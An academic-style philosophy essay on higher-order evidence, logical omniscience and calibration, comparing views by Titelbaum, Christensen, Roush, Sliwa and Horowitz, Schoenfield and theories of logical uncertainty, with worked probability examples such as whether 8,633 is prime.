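In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that evidence can never make it rational to be wrong about what rationality requires. He came to the question through logical omniscience, which he thinks is harder to give up than its critics suppose. It follows from the modest principle that one should be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. For example, nobody should be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. Since every claim entails every logical truth, logical truths deserve the highest confidence. If the requirement is weakened so that a reasoner can give credence 0.98 to "if all humans are mortal, then the human Socrates is mortal", the reasoner can be two percentage points more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. Christensen already accepts consequences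 like this, so they don't refute him, but they show how much ordinary consistency depends on certainty about logic.

Titelbaum's main argument has a single premise, which some philosophers dispute. It says that it is never rational to hold an attitude while believing that rationality forbids that attitude in one's current situation. He uses "situation" to mean the agent's evidence and whatever else determines what is rational for it, and he evaluates all of the agent's attitudes together. Rationality requires an attitude in a situation if every flawless combination of attitudes in that situation includes it, permits the attitude if at least one does, and forbids it if none does.

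Suppose, for contradiction, that a situation requires certainty of T but permits the belief that this certainty is forbidden. Then some flawless combination includes that belief. It must also include certainty of T, because the situation requires that certainty of every flawless combination. But by the premise, no flawless combination contains both, so the supposition is false. If the logician's total evidence requires her to be certain of T, then it can't also make it rational for her to believe that she shouldn't be.

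The proof shows only that the two levels have to match. Someone who thinks that news of the drug changes what the logician should believe can also make them match, by saying that she is now required to have a lower credence in T and may correctly believe this. To rule this out, Titelbaum needs a broader thesis that covers beliefs about what other situations require, including the agent's own situation before the news arrived.

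Titelbaum argues for it by examining rules of evidence. Take the rule that a person may and must believe whatever she is told. Suppose someone tells her, "It is irrational to believe what people tell you." The rule permits her to believe this, but she then believes something that, by her own lights, is irrational to believe, because she learned it by being told. The premise prohibits that state. Exempting statements that contradict the rule itself doesn't solve the problem, because several rules together can still produce it. Suppose someone tells her, "Either it is irrational to believe what people tell you, or you have no hands." This doesn't contradict the rule about testimony, so the exemption doesn't apply. She sees her hands, infers that it is irrational to believe what people tell her, and is again in the prohibited state. Titelbaum concludes that every such rule must exempt any claim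 that contradicts a truth about what rationality requires, if that truth can be known without observation.

An exemption limited to the agent's own current situation would also prevent these contradictions. He rejects it as arbitrary, arguing that whatever justifies people in believing the truth about their own situation should also justify them in believing the truth about any other. The broad thesis depends on this argument, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

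Suppose Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic, work on the same problem, and Greg gets it right while Ben makes a mistake. Titelbaum concludes from the thesis that Greg would be irrational to give up his answer when he hears Ben's. He says the same holds even if a thousand expert mathematicians tell Greg that he miscalculated, because believing them would mean having a false belief about what his original evidence required. Titelbaum concedes that this feels preposterous. He leaves open the possibility that every response available to Greg is flawed, which is close to Christensen's position.

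Even if the thesis is right, it doesn't show that the drugged logician should stay certain. It prohibits false beliefs about what rationality requires, and she can have doubts without holding one. Titelbaum allows that the mathematicians' testimony might weaken Greg's justification, as long as it never makes the opposite conclusion rational. He also leaves open whether rationality requires anything of people in cases too obscure for them to see. Support for a credence of exactly 1 in a complicated theorem therefore has to come from the argument from entailment, which makes no exception for obscure cases.

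### Skipper's objections

Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, agrees with Christensen that even a perfect reasoner should take news of the drug into account. His version of the logician, Dr Smart, has correctly proved a logical truth L and never makes mistakes in logic. But she has no independent reason to think she is immune, so he thinks it would be as dogmatic for her to stay fully confident in L as it would be for a fallible person.

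Smithies can deny that his ideal agent dismisses the news, since it accepts that its proof is probably flawed. Skipper objects that Dr Smart would then have to think that she had made a mistake and reached the truth by luck. If she proves many theorems and hears each time that she was drugged, she has to believe that one faulty proof after another happened to end in a truth. Skipper finds this plainly irrational, though he knows that some philosophers think a person can reasonably regard her own rationality as lucky.

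The objection has less force against Schwarz. Suppose that an impaired logician reaches a truth half the time and an unimpaired one always does, and that Dr Smart starts out 99% confident that the drug impairs her. If she is certain on other grounds that all of her next 20 conclusions are true, the odds that she is impaired fall from 99 to 1 to about 1 to 10,600. She should conclude that she is immune, so she has no luck to explain. But this works only if her certainty that the conclusions are true doesn't depend on her own reasoning. Smithies says that an ideal agent's beliefs rest on good reasoning, so the agent would be using conclusions from a possibly impaired faculty as evidence that the faculty is sound. It must either believe that it has been lucky or reason like the driver with the fuel gauge.

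Skipper also argues that the account distorts the distinction it relies on, between having justification for a claim and believing it in a well-founded way. Fred, a baseball fan, has strong evidence that the Red Sox will win, but believes it out of wishful thinking. His belief isn't well founded, though it could be if he based it on his evidence. That suggests a general link: someone has justification for a claim only if they could, in principle, believe it in a well-founded way. On Smithies's account, the drugged human logician is an exception. She has the strongest possible justification for certainty, yet her evidence about the drug prevents her from being certain in a well-founded way, however carefully she reasons. Skipper allows that the link may have exceptions, such as a claim that would become false if one believed it. But he thinks it holds widely enough that Smithies needs to explain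 why self-doubt is an exception.

Skipper isn't satisfied with Christensen's conflict of ideals either. If rationality requires the logician to meet each of the three ideals, it is natural to infer that it requires her to meet all three together, which is logically impossible. Christensen could reject that inference, or he could say that the logician should give up LOGIC because the other ideals take priority. Skipper sees little difference between the second reply and denying that rationality requires logical omniscience.

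Skipper himself concludes that rationality does not require certainty of every logical truth. He suggests that logic may restrict which steps of reasoning are rational without settling which states of belief are. An ideal agent would then never reason fallaciously, but could have a credence below 1 in a logical truth such as L. Skipper only sketches this idea, and Schwarz can reject a premise of Skipper's case against omniscience. Skipper addresses readers who already accept that evidence about one's reasoning can change what one should believe, and he assumes that beliefs should fit the evidence. Schwarz can reject the first assumption and accept the second by holding that all evidence supports L completely.

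### What the view says about a physical agent

Schwarz's argument that news about an agent's faculties is irrelevant applies only if no cognitive process produced the agent's certainty. No physical agent meets that condition. If a person or a program gives "8,633 is composite" credence 1, some process produced that credence, perhaps division or reading a stored table. Even if a program answers correctly about every number below 9,409 because its list of primes is complete, a report that someone has deleted an entry is relevant to whether to trust its answers. The report entails that 8,633 is composite, as it entails every truth of arithmetic, but the program can use that entailment only by working it out with the list that may be missing an entry.

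A physical agent that works by computation can't be coherent about all of logic. As Smithies notes, logical truth is undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. He doesn't think this counts against the ideal of coherence. People with Capgras delusion, for example, may be unable to stop believing that an impostor has replaced their spouse, but their belief is still irrational. Like Christensen, he requires only that people be able to come closer to the ideal.

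Smithies measures how closely an agent approximates ideal rationality by the quality of her reasoning, rather than by how close her credences are to the ideal ones. Suppose someone gets a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that she can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Raising her credence in the theorems and lowering it in the negations would bring her closer to the ideal credences, but she could do so only by guessing. The reasonable credence is 0.5 in each. On Smithies's definition, ordinary rationality requires the best option that the agent can take through good enough reasoning. He compares this to Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally the player would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit him, so he should leave the court.

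For the drugged logician, lowering her credence in T is the counterpart of leaving the court. This is puzzling on Smithies's view, because a misleading report changes neither the quality of her proof nor the ranking of her options. He answers that the report triggers another disposition, the way she handles evidence of her own impairment, and that in humans this disposition isn't reliable enough to support a high credence. He therefore agrees with Christensen that a human reasoner should lower her credence, but his standard, like Christensen's ideals, doesn't determine by how much.

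Titelbaum considers the objection that Greg can't tell whether he or Ben got the answer right. He replies that his principle is conditional: if a person drew the right conclusion, abandoning it is a mistake. The principle isn't meant to help Greg determine whether he did. If Ben misapplies it, that mistake stems from his original one. Titelbaum adds that if Greg could see the entailment before he met Ben, he can see it just as well afterwards. That may be true if Greg learns only that Ben disagrees, but it is much less clear if he is told that his ability to see entailments is impaired.

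The reply is a reasonable defence of a standard for judging beliefs, which is all Titelbaum claims to offer, but it gives the reasoner little guidance. Suppose 1,000 reasoners have worked out whether 8,633 is prime, 700 of them correctly, and all then hear that their arithmetic is impaired. By this standard, only the 700 should keep their answers. But each reasoner thinks it is one of the 700, so if all try to comply, 300 stay certain of a falsehood. A colleague who knows the factors can use the standard to pick out those 300, but the reasoners need a rule they can follow without knowing which group they are in.

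## The view that conclusions are readings from a fallible instrument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the idea that reasoners should treat their own conclusions as readings from a fallible instrument, an idea that the philosophers Roger White and Sherrilyn Roush both examined in 2009. Someone who reads a thermometer usually can't tell whether a particular reading is wrong, but she may know how often such thermometers are wrong, and she can trust the reading accordingly. On this view, a reasoner treats "I concluded that 8,633 is prime" as a fact about a device, like "the thermometer shows 20 degrees", and asks how probable it is that 8,633 is prime given that this device produced that conclusion. All 1,000 of the reasoners with impaired arithmetic could follow this advice, since none of them would have to know whether its conclusion was right.

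The calculation needs three numbers. One is the credence before the reading, which is 0.41 for a reasoner that knows only the size of 8,633 and that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. The other two are error rates, because a reasoner can miss a factor and call a composite number prime, or invent a factor and call a prime number composite. Suppose a sober reasoner misses a factor 5% of the time and invents one 0.5% of the time. Of 10,000 numbers like 8,633, about 4,100 are prime, and the reasoner calls 4,080 of these prime. It also calls 295 of the 5,900 composite numbers prime. So 4,080 of its 4,375 "prime" verdicts are right, or about 93%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one line:

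P(prime | verdict "prime") = (0.41 × 0.995) / (0.41 × 0.995 + 0.59 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93

An impaired reasoner might miss a factor 50% of the time and report one that doesn't exist 10% of the time. When it concludes that a number is prime, a credence of only 0.56 is justified.

| Reasoner | "Prime" verdicts that are right | "Composite" verdicts that are right | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
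| Sober | 93% | 99.6% | 97% |
| Impaired | 56% | 88% | 66% |

The reasoner that found 89 × 97 and then learned of its impairment should therefore lower its credence in "composite" from above 0.99 to 0.88. It keeps most of its confidence because even an impaired reasoner reports false factors much less often than it misses real ones. Neither Christensen's three ideals nor Smithies's standard produces a numerical credence like this.

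If the reading is uninformative, the calculation returns the credence the reasoner started with. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, shows this for an instrument that gives the right answer with the same probability r whichever answer is true. When r is 0.5, the reading has no effect on the result of Bayes' theorem. A reasoner whose verdicts on numbers like 8,633 are no better than coin flips should therefore return to the starting credence of 0.41, not 0.5.

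### Why a coherent reasoner can't use the method

A coherent agent starts with a credence of 0 that 8,633 is prime. In the formula for the sober reasoner, this makes the numerator 0 × 0.995, so the agent's credence stays at 0. It also stays at 0 with the impaired reasoner's error rates, and with any others that allow a "prime" verdict. The agent learns from the verdict only that its device has made a mistake.

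Thermometers don't raise this problem because temperature is contingent, and a coherent agent can be uncertain about it. Such an agent can also have a credence of 0.41 that the number on a face-down card is prime, if it knows only the number's rough size and that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. Once it turns the card over and sees 8,633, its credence has to drop to 0. The instrument method works only for a reasoner that can see the number and remain as uncertain as it was when the card was face down, so the reasoner must already lack logical omniscience when it sets its starting credence. The method can then explain how to adjust a credence of 0.41 after a fallible calculation, but not why a rational agent may start with that credence.

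### Roush's re-calibration equation

Roush has developed a version of the idea that doesn't need separate error rates. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, lets q stand for a claim, P(q) for a person's credence in it, and x for the value of that credence. PR is an objective probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The person's reliability about q is the number y in this equation:

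PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

So y is the objective probability that q is true when this person believes it to degree x. If an eyewitness is 95% sure that the murderer is number 3 in the line-up, and such a witness is right 70% of the time when she is that sure, then x is 0.95 and y is 0.70. The values of y for every x form her calibration curve, which psychologists can estimate by testing people.

Roush's rule for changing one's mind is:

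Pₙ₊₁(q) = Pₙ(q | Pₙ(q) = x and PR(q | Pₙ(q) = x) = y) = y

Pₙ is the person's credence function before she takes account of her reliability, and Pₙ₊₁ is her credence function afterwards. A witness who learns that her credence of 0.95 indicates an objective probability of 0.70 should lower it to 0.70.

Roush derives this from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires people to match their credences to what they take the objective chances to be. Even if a person's credence in q is x, and the objective probability of q given that credence is y, the objective probability of q need not be y, because having a certain credence doesn't make it objectively probable that one has it. Roush therefore uses a conditional version of the principle: given that B is true and that the objective probability of q given B is y, one's credence in q should be y. Here B is the fact that the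 person's credence in q is x. Roush otherwise assumes only that the person is coherent and learns by conditionalization.

The rule can also raise a credence. A forecaster who learns that it rains on 80% of the days when she gives rain a 60% chance should raise her 60% forecasts to 80%. Her original forecast still matters, because it determines which point on the curve applies.

The rule suits contingent claims like these, but it doesn't give a useful number for the claim that 8,633 is prime. Objective probabilities obey the same axioms as coherent credences, so the objective probability of that claim is 0 whatever anyone believes about it. Its calibration curve is therefore flat at 0, and a reasoner that knew the curve would know that 8,633 is not prime. To get a useful number, one has to replace the claim with something like "a verdict of this kind, reached in this way, is right", which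 is the same kind of case as the face-down card.

### The pilot who may lack oxygen

People rarely know their calibration curves. A pilot who realizes that she is at 10,500 feet doesn't learn that she is short of oxygen, how badly it would affect her, or whether it would make her too optimistic about her fuel. For such cases Roush adapts a rule of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which handles uncertain evidence by averaging over the possibilities:

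P_f(F) = P_i(F | R) × P_f(R) + P_i(F | not-R) × P_f(not-R)

F is the claim that there is enough fuel. P_i and P_f are the pilot's credences before and after she takes the altitude into account. R is the claim that her original credence x was reliable, meaning that the objective probability of F, given that she believed it to degree x, was also x.

Suppose the pilot was 99% sure of F, and half of all people at that altitude suffer from lack of oxygen, so her credence in R is 0.5. If she was reliable, her credence in F should be 0.99. If she wasn't, she has no idea what it should be, and Roush sets it at 0.5, the average of all the numbers from 0 to 1. Her new credence in F is therefore 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745. If she were 70% sure that she was unreliable, it would be about 0.65. If she had started at 0.70 and been 50% sure that she was unreliable, it would fall only to 0.60. A pilot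 who knew that lack of oxygen makes people overestimate their fuel would use a figure below 0.5 for the unreliable case.

These numbers are sensible, but a coherent pilot could hardly have had them before she looked at the altimeter. Her original credence of 0.99 in F must also be a weighted average of her credences in the same two cases. If those are 0.99 when she is reliable and 0.5 when she isn't, the average is 0.99 only if she was certain of being reliable. (Under a related principle, Synchronic Reflection, a person's credence in q, given that her current credence in q is x, should be x.) One could reply that the altitude changes what being unreliable would mean, because ordinary slips are small and can be in either direction, while lack of oxygen can make a calculation worthless. That is plausible, but it gives up part of Jeffrey's rule, which keeps the credences for the two cases fixed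 while their weights change.

### Arguments about very small risks

In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a related rule for estimates of very improbable disasters:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A is the proposition that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The result is an average weighted by how likely the reasoning is to be good, as in Roush's rule for the pilot.

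Suppose a safety analysis concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, to the chance of disaster. The total is about 100 times the figure in the analysis, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the analysis until it gives one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 1%. A second, independent analysis could lower it much more by making an undetected flaw less likely.

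The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A). A flawed argument for safety is not an argument for danger, so this probability may be very low too. If it were also one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw would make no difference. The reasoner has to estimate it from what they know apart from the argument, just as the 0.41 for 8,633 comes from what they know apart from the division.

The rule is a theorem of probability, so every coherent agent already satisfies it. But a coherent agent can doubt only an argument's premises, not its arithmetic. A real risk analyst should let P(not A) include calculation errors, which requires departing from the axioms here as well.

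### Keeping the disputed reasoning out

A reasoner could make any of these methods useless by choosing a convenient estimate of its own reliability. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes Alicia, who learns two things from a reliable source. Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola both were. Alicia correctly infers that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was, and is 99% sure of this. She then finds out that someone has slipped her a drug that disrupts complicated logical reasoning about birthdays. When she has taken it before and felt this sure about problems just like this one, she was wrong 30% of the time. Christensen thinks she should lower her credence to about 0.7. She shouldn't argue that her conclusion follows from what the source told her, so she got it right and the drug must not have affected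 her today.

Christensen's Independence principle prohibits that argument. To apply the principle, one first asks what credence in a claim the evidence directly supports, ignoring any doubts about the reasoner. One then asks, without using the evidence's direct bearing on the claim, how likely the claim is to be true given that a relevantly similar agent reached that credence by reasoning from its evidence. The reasoner's final credence should reflect this probability, and Christensen prefers that the two be equal.

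Christensen thinks a reasoner need not set aside all the evidence she reasoned from. Suppose two friends with equally good records work out their shares of a restaurant bill and disagree. One of them knows that the other often makes mistakes when the total contains a 7, and this total contains three 7s. On this view, she may use that fact even though she also calculated her share from the total. She may also take into account that she felt clear-headed or used a statistical method. But she may not rely on her calculation being correct to show that her friend's is wrong.

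The principle also has to work when one piece of evidence supports two conclusions. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor uses a single blood test to rule out two diseases, one by a simple inference and the other by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only statistical thinking. She sets aside what the test directly shows about both diseases and asks how reliable each of her conclusions is. She can remain confident that the patient doesn't have the first disease, because her simple inference is still reliable, but she should lose confidence about the second. She is still relying on the test, because she would not have reached either conclusion without it.

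Christensen thinks Alicia should also give about 0.7 credence to the logical truth that *if* the source's two statements are true, then Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was. No ordinary conditional probability of a logical truth can be that low, and he accepts that the credences his principle uses are not conditional probabilities. He thus gives up the axiom that prevents a coherent agent from using the instrument method. But he doesn't replace it with other rules, so the 0.7 depends on Alicia's record and on judgment about which parts of her situation matter.

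### Whether the original evidence still counts

Critics often complain that the instrument view discards the evidence the reasoner started with. Sliwa and Horowitz (2015), in *Respecting All The Evidence*, make this complaint about a rule they take from White and call Guess Calibration. Under this rule, a reasoner who concludes q should give q a credence equal to the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 90% or 50% reliable, her credence should be the average, 0.7.

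Sliwa and Horowitz imagine Anton, an anaesthesiologist who correctly works out from a patient's records that dose B is right and dose A is wrong. The hospital's chef then tells him that his breakfast contained mushrooms that impair reasoning, and that doctors in his condition choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were ordinary, but Anton has no way of knowing that. His colleague Anna studies the same records, wrongly concludes that dose A is right, and is told the same story. According to Guess Calibration, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Anna 60% confident in A, and both are then fully rational. The records affect each doctor's confidence only through the conclusion that doctor drew from them.

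The problem is worse when there is no news about mushrooms. Suppose the evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, but someone with no reason to doubt herself misreads it and ends up with a credence of 0.8 in the claim's negation. Her credence satisfies Guess Calibration, even though it rests on a misreading.

Sliwa and Horowitz propose Evidential Calibration instead. When a person's evidence favours q over not-q, her credence in q should equal the expected reliability of her educated guess that q. An educated guess is the answer she would give if she had to choose. Under this principle, Anton should still be 60% confident in B, because the records favour B. Anna should be too, so her 60% confidence in A is a mistake.

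In her Encyclopedia entry, Roush objects that Anna can't follow this rule. Anna thinks the records favour A, and the chef's story gives her no way to find out that they favour B. The reasoner that missed the factor 89 is in the same position. Its evidence favours "composite", as it does for every reasoner that sees the number 8,633, but to apply the rule correctly it would have to find the factor. Roush's own equation starts from the credence a person actually has, so Anna could use it. But it again gives the same result for her and Anton if their calibration curves are the same. As with Titelbaum's principle, the choice is between a standard for judging reasoners and a rule they can follow.

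Evidential Calibration also leaves out how strong the evidence is. If Anton expects to be right 60% of the time, he should be 60% confident in B whether the records support B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz answer that strong evidence doesn't always protect a conclusion from doubts about one's reasoning. A proof supports a theorem as strongly as anything could, yet such doubts easily undermine confidence in a complicated proof. They add that stronger evidence often raises the credence indirectly, because it usually makes people more reliable. The philosopher Katia Vavova argues that the clarity of the evidence matters more than its strength. Someone with messy evidence should already have allowed for mistakes, so learning that she is unreliable should change her confidence less. Sliwa and Horowitz concede that their rule gives the original evidence a fairly small part, since it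 determines which answer to favour but the degree of confidence depends on reliability.

Anton will also think that his credence is, on average, too high. He knows that the rational credence in B is 0.6 if the records favour B and 0.4 if they favour A. If he is 60% sure that they favour B, his expected value for the rational credence is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, yet the rule requires him to stay at 0.6. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this result. They think that some uncertainty about what one's evidence supports is reasonable, and that their rule still prevents the worst mismatches, such as being almost certain of B while thinking that the records probably favour A.

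### Which past cases to count

All these methods need a figure for reliability, and that figure depends on which cases one counts. The number 8,633 belongs to several classes of cases, and the program whose list of primes lacks 89 has a different reliability for each. It correctly classifies more than 99.9% of all numbers below 9,409, but only about 99.7% of its "prime" verdicts in that range are correct. The figure falls to 98% for "prime" verdicts between 8,000 and 9,200, to 93% (13 out of 14) for those between 8,600 and 8,700, and to 0% for composite numbers whose smallest prime factor is 89.

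Independence rules out the class of numbers whose smallest factor is 89, because one could put 8,633 in it only by doing the disputed calculation correctly. It doesn't determine which of the other classes to use. A natural policy is to use the narrowest class with good records, but narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only 8,633.

Christensen intends the phrase "relevantly similar agent" to cover the factors that affect reliability, and he discusses one way to handle uncertainty about them. Gabi learns about a drug that disrupts only modus ponens, the inference from "if X then Y" and X to Y. People on the drug get that inference wrong 30% of the time. Gabi then hears the facts about the birthdays but hasn't yet worked anything out. Gabi's expected reliability depends on how likely Gabi is to use modus ponens, perhaps by accident. If that probability is one half,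 and other methods of reasoning are practically perfect, the expected error rate is 15% and the credence should be 0.85. Roush similarly lets a person average over the possible calibration curves, granting that nobody could gather enough evidence to be certain of the person's curve for one claim in one set of circumstances.

Averaging gives an answer whenever the reasoner can assign weights to the classes, but choosing those weights requires judgment. The choice matters less if mistakes are random slips that affect all numbers of similar size about equally, because most reasonable classes will then give similar rates. With a systematic bug, the rates can differ as widely as they do for the program that lacks 89.

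Sliwa and Horowitz let a reasoner with no track record assume that she assesses evidence well, which puts her in the same position as someone with a long record of perfect reasoning. They find this odd but prefer it to the alternative, because a person who had to establish the reliability of every method before using it could never begin. Christensen also allows some default self-trust, which evidence can strengthen or weaken. Someone who also has reason to doubt how she judges her own reliability may face a regress of doubts, and neither paper claims to solve this.

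### The charge of fallacy

Calibrationism, the family of views that tie credence to reliability, invites neglect of the base rate, which is how common something is before one looks at the particular case. The sober reasoner is right in 97% of all its verdicts on numbers like 8,633. If it adopts that figure as its credence in "prime", it will use 0.97 instead of 0.93. The impaired reasoner will use 0.66 instead of 0.56. The error can be much larger. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a claim, reasons her way to accepting it, and then learns that her reasoning was no better than a coin flip. If she matches her credence to her reliability, she will drop to 0.5, although the worthless reasoning gave her no reason to abandon her original 0.8. Schoenfield refers to Yoaav Isaacs's 2021 paper *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* in explaining that such news should only undo the change that the reading caused.

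A defender can avoid this by defining reliability more carefully. As Sliwa and Horowitz present White's idea, once a person knows which answer a process gave, she should use its expected reliability *given that it gave that answer*. For the sober reasoner's "prime" verdict, that is 93%, the same figure that Bayes' theorem gives. Roush can make a similar reply, because her calibration curve is specific to each claim. If a friend with an excellent record in arithmetic says that two people owe $500 each for an ordinary dinner, the objective probability that he is right is tiny, despite his record and however confident he is.

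So the charge succeeds against a reasoner that adopts its overall success rate, but not against one that takes the base rate into account, which requires a prior credence. Experience of restaurants supplies one for the dinner bill. For 8,633, the prior has to be something like 0.41, but a coherent agent's prior can only be 0.

### Schoenfield's two kinds of credence

Schoenfield tries to keep both Bayes' theorem and the doubt. In her example, a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia gets a message asking whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles instead. Her initial credence that she does is 0.5. The gauge readings either strongly support "enough" or equally strongly support "not enough", and she correctly concludes that they support "enough". Ground control then tells her, wrongly, that she has been short of oxygen and that pilots in that state evaluate such readings no better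 than chance. Many philosophers think she should return to 0.5.

On the usual Bayesian account, she shouldn't. Before she boarded, her credence in "enough" given those readings was already high, and the later state of her brain doesn't change what the readings indicate about the fuel, so if she conditionalizes, she ignores ground control.

The instrument view seems to solve this. Suppose the pilot starts with a credence of 0.5 that the readings support "enough". Her judgment that they do is itself a reading, and it raises this credence. The news from ground control cancels that reading and returns the credence to 0.5. Her credence that she has enough fuel rises and falls with the first credence.

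Schoenfield argues that this account is self-defeating if what the pilot doubts is what her evidence makes it *rational* to believe, because rationality would then be both what the instrument measures and what governs how she uses it. Suppose she is 50% sure that the gauge readings justify a credence of 0.9 in "enough" and 50% sure that they justify 0.1. According to a widely held principle, she should then adopt the average, 0.5. But in that case the gauge readings by themselves make 0.5 rational, so they support neither answer. Attributing the support to the gauge readings together with her judgment about them doesn't solve the problem. If she accepted this, she would know that the gauge readings alone support neither answer, so she could not sincerely judge that they support "enough", and without that judgment the instrument gives no reading.

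To solve this problem, Schoenfield suggests distinguishing two kinds of credence. A person's *reflective* credence is the credence she would have after careful and unlimited thought, and her *instantaneous* credence is the one she has before thinking. Before the flight, the pilot's reflective credence in "enough" given the gauge readings is high, and her instantaneous credence is 0.5. When she works through the readings, she treats the result as an expert's report, and her instantaneous credence rises. When she hears about the lack of oxygen, she stops treating what she concludes on the plane as expert opinion, and her instantaneous credence falls back. She is then uncertain about what she would conclude on reflection, which is a psychological fact, rather than about what rationality requires.

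Her reflective credence also drops while she is on the plane, but not by conditionalization. Schoenfield compares it to the opinion a person would have after reading every paper within arm's reach. If someone moves the newspaper with the weather forecast across the room, that opinion changes, although the person has learned nothing. Similarly, the result of clear thinking on the ground is no longer within the pilot's reach. Schoenfield offers this as a sketch of how people respond to such news and doesn't claim that it describes an ideally rational agent.

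The sketch accounts naturally for the credence of 0.41 that 8,633 is prime. This is the reasoner's instantaneous credence, its reflective credence is 0, and trial division is a fallible way to find the reflective credence. But the pilot's instantaneous credences can satisfy the axioms because her claim about fuel is contingent, whereas a credence of 0.41 in a false claim of arithmetic violates them even if we call it instantaneous. A reasoner that treats its calculations as instruments still needs an account of how to assign credences to mathematical claims before calculating and how to revise them as the results come in.

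## The view that reasoning errors are a kind of logical uncertainty

Theories of logical uncertainty are meant to supply the starting credence that the instrument method needs, and some researchers think a good theory would cover reasoning errors too. Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is prime. Arithmetic determines whether the program is right, but a reasoner that hasn't checked can be uncertain about it, as it can about a distant digit of π. *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of logical induction, gives "this computer program has a bug in it" as an example of a logical claim that hasn't yet been proved, alongside a famous conjecture in number theory.

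This view is a natural way to think about bugs, because whether a program with given source code always meets a precise specification is a mathematical question. The view fits slips and hardware faults less well, because these are physical events that nobody could discover by thinking about the source code. A theory of logical uncertainty can cover them only if it also handles evidence about the physical world.

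### Coherence with what the reasoner has worked out

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the probability axioms so that they apply to what is possible as far as the reasoner can tell, rather than to what is logically possible. Gaifman's 2004 version requires coherence only within a limited set of sentences, and only with the logical connections that the reasoner can establish within that set. Richard Pettigrew has since developed Hacking's idea into a formal theory, which *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (Staffel and De Bona, 2023) extends.

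The theory starts from a set of personally possible worlds, each of which labels every sentence the reasoner has an opinion about as true or false. A world may violate logic by labeling a contradiction true, or a claim and its negation both true, if the reasoner hasn't ruled this out. The reasoner's credences are coherent in the new sense if there is a way to weight the worlds, with weights summing to 1, so that its credence in each sentence equals the total weight of the worlds that label it true.

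A reasoner that hasn't divided 8,633 by anything larger than 5 can give a weight of 0.41 to the worlds where the number is prime and 0.59 to the rest. A bookmaker who knows the factors can still win money from it. But the bets no longer count against the reasoner's rationality, because it doesn't lose them in every world it considers possible.

The change also removes the conflict Christensen found in the logician's ordinary opinions. The axioms required her credence in "not-T or C" (her theorem is false or it will rain) to be both 0.30 and 0.31, because not-T is logically impossible and so can't be true together with C. If not-T is personally possible, not-T and C can be true together. If she treats T and the weather as independent, her credence in "not-T or C" should be 0.01 + 0.30 − 0.003, or 0.307, and nothing requires a different figure.

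The instrument method now also works, because the reasoner can give weight to worlds in which 8,633 is composite but its own division returns "prime". With the sober reasoner's error rates, conditionalizing on a "prime" verdict gives 0.93 as before, but no axiom forces the starting credence to 0.

However, the theory constrains only how credences fit together, not where they come from. A reasoner that gives 8,633 a credence of 0.99 of being prime, for no reason, is also coherent in this sense. So is someone who hasn't noticed that the number is odd and is fairly sure that it is even.

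Dogramaci looks to the rules of reasoning for the missing constraint. These rules don't allow anyone to go directly from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem, which says that every natural number is the sum of four squares, but they do allow a person to reach it through small steps. They don't oblige anyone to draw every trivial consequence of what they believe. They create an obligation only when the reasoner is interested in a claim, or ought to be. Dogramaci is open to the idea that a creature that followed the right rules relentlessly and flawlessly would end up with coherent credences, though on this view a reasoner doesn't have to be coherent from the start.

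Dogramaci has only begun to work out the rules for credences, so we can't yet tell from his theory whether 0.41 is right. He also says that a reasoner can forget its premises and still rationally believe the conclusion. If someone learned a claim from Smith, forgot where she learned it, and later hears that Smith is a liar, she is still justified in believing it. By the same logic, a reasoner could keep its belief about 8,633 after hearing that its arithmetic was impaired last June, as long as it had forgotten that it did the division then.

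### Becoming certain of a miscalculation

The reasoner has correctly ruled out every possible factor of 8,633 up to 83 and is about 98% sure that the number is prime. Suppose it then makes a mistake in the last division and wrongly rules out 89 × 97, the only factorization left. What should it now believe?

According to Staffel and De Bona, the reasoner should scale up its credences in the remaining possibilities and become certain that 8,633 is prime. They defend superconditionalization, a generalized form of conditionalization that applies the same scaling to the weights of personally possible worlds. Unlike ordinary conditionalization, the rule applies even if the reasoner had no credence in any sentence that describes exactly what it has learned. The rule also doesn't require that the reasoner be logically infallible or that what it has "learned" be true.

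The usual betting argument for conditionalization requires the evidence to be true. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E". If it becomes certain of E, conditionalization sets its credence in X to 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. Suppose the agent plans to set that credence to 0.4 instead. A bookmaker can sell it one ticket for $40 that pays $100 if X and E are both true, and another for $8 that pays $40 if E is false. Once the agent is certain of E, the bookmaker buys a ticket from it for $40 that pays $100 if X is true. If E is true, the two $100 tickets cancel out and the agent has lost $8. But if the agent has become certain of E and E is false, it loses $68 if X is true and gains $32 if X is false, so it is no longer sure to lose money.

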